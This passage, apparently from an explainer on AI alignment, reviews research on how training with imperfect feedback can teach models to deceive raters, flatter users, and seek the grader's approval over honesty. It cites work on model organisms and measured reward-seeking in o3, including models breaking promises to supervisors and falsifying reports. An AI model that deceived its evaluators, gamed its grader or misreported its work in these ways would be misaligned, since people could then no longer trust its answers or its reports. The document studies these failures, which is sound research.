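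The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so those cases cannot distinguish between them. If a few thefts in the training data fool the labelers, the human simulator has the lower loss. Better-informed labelers would avoid some of these mistakes, but a reporter could then simulate them instead.

Ajeya Cotra made a broader argument in a 2022 essay about a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a highly capable model called Alex with human feedback and automated rewards. Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so it reinforces deception when deception scores higher than honesty. The essay's *Appendices*, on Cold Takes, argue that several simple remedies would each change Alex's best strategy but not its pursuit of reward.

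One remedy is to have people who know more evaluate how Alex treats people who know less. Alex might talk to third-graders while sixth-graders judge its honesty, then to sixth-graders while ninth-graders judge, and so on. This would discourage some deception, but the sequence has to end with the best evaluators Magma can find. Alex could act as though they were judging every conversation and still mislead them where they are wrong. Cotra compares this to a medieval Church relying on its best scholars for feedback, where complete honesty would still not have been the best strategy.

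Magma could also require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to provide and conclusive, but less well in policy or economics, where people find many flawed arguments persuasive. In the chatbot example, requiring justifications would lower the 80% approval rate more for some kinds of falsehood than for others.

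More varied training data might also help. Cotra accepts that it can correct narrow proxies, as when a maze agent sees gems of many colours and can no longer rely on colour. Feedback from people with different biases might make some manipulation less rewarding. But a capable model could look for clues about who is judging each answer, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everyone.

### Why the intended goal might survive

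A learner may still settle on the intended goal if that goal is easier to learn, even when the proxy fits the labels slightly better. An intended goal can survive rare mistakes in the labels for the same reasons, described in earlier sections, that a proxy survives rare examples that contradict it.

In the chatbot example, the average loss for "be true" is only 0.0083 nats per answer above the best possible. If training stops within 0.01 nats of the best possible loss, the intended goal meets that threshold whatever the size of the dataset. A network could also pursue truth and memorize the raters' mistakes. Memorization would then help, as it did when Bayat and colleagues' regression model learned the true curve and used the noise features to fit errors in the targets.

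How long this protection lasts depends on how predictable the raters' mistakes are. Random slips have no pattern for a network to learn. Falsehoods that convince raters may share a confident tone or a particular kind of citation, and one rule based on those features can then account for thousands of mistakes. Longer training also reduces the tolerance, which makes small gains from the proxy matter more.

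Christiano and colleagues considered whether the honest reporter might be simpler or need less computation than a reporter that has to simulate a person. But they objected that translating the predictor's knowledge gets harder as the predictor becomes more complex, while simulating a person does not. The honest reporter could therefore be easier to learn in a small system but harder in a large one.

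Cotra responds that anyone who expects a powerful model not to maximize reward is claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent is consistently suboptimal. She says successful predictions of such failures would change her mind. For example, researchers might show that a model can recognize red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead.

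Some of the evidence in the previous sections is roughly of this kind. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' maze agents kept going to the corner even though this lost them reward in the 1% of training levels that rewarded something else. Ordinary training often fails to teach models to exploit rare opportunities for reward, so it might also fail to teach dishonesty that only rarely increases reward. But those agents could not reason about how their training worked, and a model that can might recognize a rare opportunity without having practised exploiting it.

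Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motivations that would do about as well as possible in training, and that it is far from certain to emerge. It mentions *inoculation prompting* as a way to make aligned motivations competitive. This method adds an instruction to the training prompt to do what the faulty reward encourages. A model that exploits a weak test is then following instructions, so the reward no longer penalizes doing so.

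### Labels from a weaker model

In *weak-to-strong* training, a strong pretrained model (the student) learns from labels produced by a weaker model (the teacher). The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher, which gives some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the data contains few examples from a minority group, such as cows in a desert. The teacher first learns from a small set of examples whose labels are correct apart from random noise. A fraction η_ℓ of these examples belongs to the minority group. The teacher then labels a much larger set with a minority fraction of η_u, and the student learns from those labels.

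For a regression model, they proved that the student outperforms its teacher whenever the two fractions are equal and the teacher has labelled enough examples. When the fractions differ, the student may fail to outperform the teacher even with unlimited examples. The student's advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. If 1% of the teacher's examples are from the minority, this quantity is zero when the second set also has 1%, 0.0016 when it has 5%, and 0.24 when it has 50%.

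Balancing the student's training data can therefore reduce the student's advantage over the teacher. This is probably because the teacher learned little about the minority from its own small training set, so a balanced second set contains more examples that it labels badly. For example, if pictures of cows in the desert are added, the teacher still has to label them, and it may get many wrong. The paper's experiments on synthetic regression and real classification tasks supported the theory.

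The teacher in this theory is less misleading than the raters in the chatbot example. It can represent the correct rule, and its errors come from having too few labelled examples, so more examples would help. The theorem compares the student with its teacher, so a smaller advantage over the teacher does not necessarily mean a worse student.

Liu, Dong and Lei improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This method needed no group labels and gave consistent gains across ten teacher-student pairs on image benchmarks including Waterbirds and BFFHQ.

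### Labels from the model itself

*Consistency training* encourages a model to give similar outputs when a question is rephrased or when it answers the same question several times. Many versions use the model's own answers as labels, so they need few or no human labels. If the model already follows a proxy, the labels it produces may follow that proxy too.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven such methods on 108 *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault. They made the organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the methods that generate labels, each organism labeled new examples and was then trained on them.

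One fault was sycophancy in arithmetic. During the first stage of training, users asked whether their answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers was right, and it always was. "Agree with the user" and "check the arithmetic" therefore fitted every example equally well. In the test, users proposed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. (The correct answer is 6.)

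Consistency training usually made the sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, it reduced sycophancy in only 12% to 42% of runs. It more often reduced *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, and *emergent misalignment*, where training on narrow bad behaviour such as risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs, and two reduced emergent misalignment in 74% to 76% of runs.

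The fault closest to the grass example involved restaurant reviews. The researchers selected training reviews so that the word "ambiance" went with scores of 3 or 4, then reversed the relationship in the test. Consistency training had little systematic effect on how much the models relied on this cue. This is expected if a model uses the cue to label new reviews, because its labels then contain no evidence against the cue.

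Africa and Mani propose that consistency training reinforces faults that are stable across different versions of a question and suppresses those that vary. They also prove that if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to be misaligned, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one never reduces misalignment, and the effect grows with the number of answers.

For example, suppose 60% of a model's answers wrongly agree with the user, and these always score higher than its honest answers. The highest-scoring of three answers is then honest only if all three are honest, which happens 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the time. Selecting the top scorer therefore raises the share of sycophantic labels from 60% to 93.6%. If honest answers always scored higher, the share would fall to 21.6%.

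Selection explains only part of these results, because training on the model's own answers without any selection produced much of the reduction in the less stable faults. Selection and refinement contributed to the increase in sycophancy. Consistency training can remove some bad behaviour, but before relying on it, a developer would need to know which kind of fault a model has.

### The grader as a proxy

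In reinforcement learning, a *grader* is a program or model that scores answers. "Do what the grader rewards" is an unusual proxy because the grader defines the reward. A policy that predicted the grader perfectly would lose no reward in any training episode. It would earn as much as a policy that pursues the intended goal when the grader is right, and more when the grader is wrong.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to measure how far models follow this proxy. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what earns that grader's approval. A model can earn a high reward without being reward-seeking if it has learned good habits.

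Their method changes a model's beliefs about the grader and measures whether its behaviour changes too. The team fine-tuned models on invented articles, memos and textbooks describing a world in which a claim about what the grader wants was true. Making the claim in a prompt would be unreliable, because the model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. The documents described what was rewarded but not how AI models responded, so that a model could not copy the behaviour from them.

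At first, each set of documents covered only one party's preferences. This gave misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The team therefore set two parties against each other. In one copy of a model, they instilled the belief that the grader rewards a feature f and that another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. In a second copy, they reversed the preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy's answers show f, the gap is

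R(grader prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(grader prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. To check the method, the team trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model was trained to please. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, which the team attributes mainly to weak training.

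They then studied four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They first tested coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. For each stage, they trained 36 copies and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. The average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early stage to the late one, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

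Another experiment made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

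| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. At the late stage, the model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The late model's rate was close to 87% before it trained on any documents, so the larger change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

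The team also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in scoring. For one coding-style feature, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points in the trained version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original.

These results are good evidence that the late o3 model was more sensitive to beliefs about its grader. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning generally has this effect, because the stages come from a single run. The team examined other explanations, such as later models learning the documents' content better, and judged that none accounted for the change, but they could not rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the same approach on Olmo 3, an open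 model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right.

### More variety can favour a general strategy

Adding examples that contradict a proxy usually makes training more varied. But when a proxy works in every environment, more variety may favour it over narrower strategies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for such effects, called the *trait selection decomposition*. The framework describes the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with total computation fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

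The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives a simple picture of how a trait spreads. If a model's future attempts resemble its past ones in proportion to the reward they earned, the share of attempts with a trait changes by

Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

Suppose 10% of attempts include reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.9, while the rest earn 0.6. The average reward is 0.63 and the covariance between including this reasoning and reward is 0.027, so the share of attempts that include it rises by 4.3 percentage points, to 14.3%. The share would rise just as much if the reasoning were useless but happened to accompany better answers.

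*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this with a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but the researchers also gave actions a trait that correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no action had the trait, it could not spread, whatever the correlation.

An invented example shows why variety matters when computation is fixed. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which starts with a weight of 1%. Suppose also that reasoning about the grader works in every environment but starts with a weight of one in a million. Training runs for 1,000 rounds, and each round in an environment where a strategy works multiplies that strategy's weight by 1.01.

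With one environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, and the shortcut stays 10,000 times more common. With 100 environments, each shortcut grows for only 10 rounds, to about 1.1%. Reasoning about the grader grows in all 1,000 rounds, increasing about 21,000-fold to 2.1%. It ends up more common than any of the shortcuts, although it was no more effective than they were in any single environment.

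*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very unlikely at the start, enough variety in the environments can make it dominate after training. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Cotra's appendices made a similar argument earlier, in qualitative terms. A model can memorize simple habits that cover a narrow set of tasks, but when tasks are very varied, it may do better by reasoning about how to earn reward in each one.

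Varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, whether they are good or bad. These include arithmetic and trying to do what the user wants, as well as reward-seeking. In the chatbot example, variety would favour both honesty and approval-seeking over a rule such as "write long answers", but approval-seeking would still do better than honesty on the convincing falsehoods. Adding new subjects would not change that unless the raters judged the answers in those subjects more accurately.

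### Training that carries over

The usual response to bad behaviour is to train against it. Højmark and colleagues point out that such training may change only what a model believes is rewarded in the situations it trained on. In a summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they add that a model pursuing the grader's approval may also score highly on alignment evaluations, which makes a good score harder to interpret.

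Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models show how much the kind of training data can matter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes a test made up of fictional dilemmas in which a model could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A model could score better just by learning how to act in that kind of scenario.

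Other kinds of training data generalized further. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. These materials may have made the intended goal easier to learn, much as pretraining on more text made grammatical rules easier for RoBERTa to adopt.

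OpenAI reports a similar result. It used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic conversations, and the improvements extended to situations unlike those in training and persisted under adversarial pressure. Here the reward targeted the intended behaviour, so wider training could strengthen that behaviour.

Both companies measured behaviour, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on what the models believe evaluators want. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly by instilling in the models the belief that graders reward dishonesty and measuring how much of the improvement remains.
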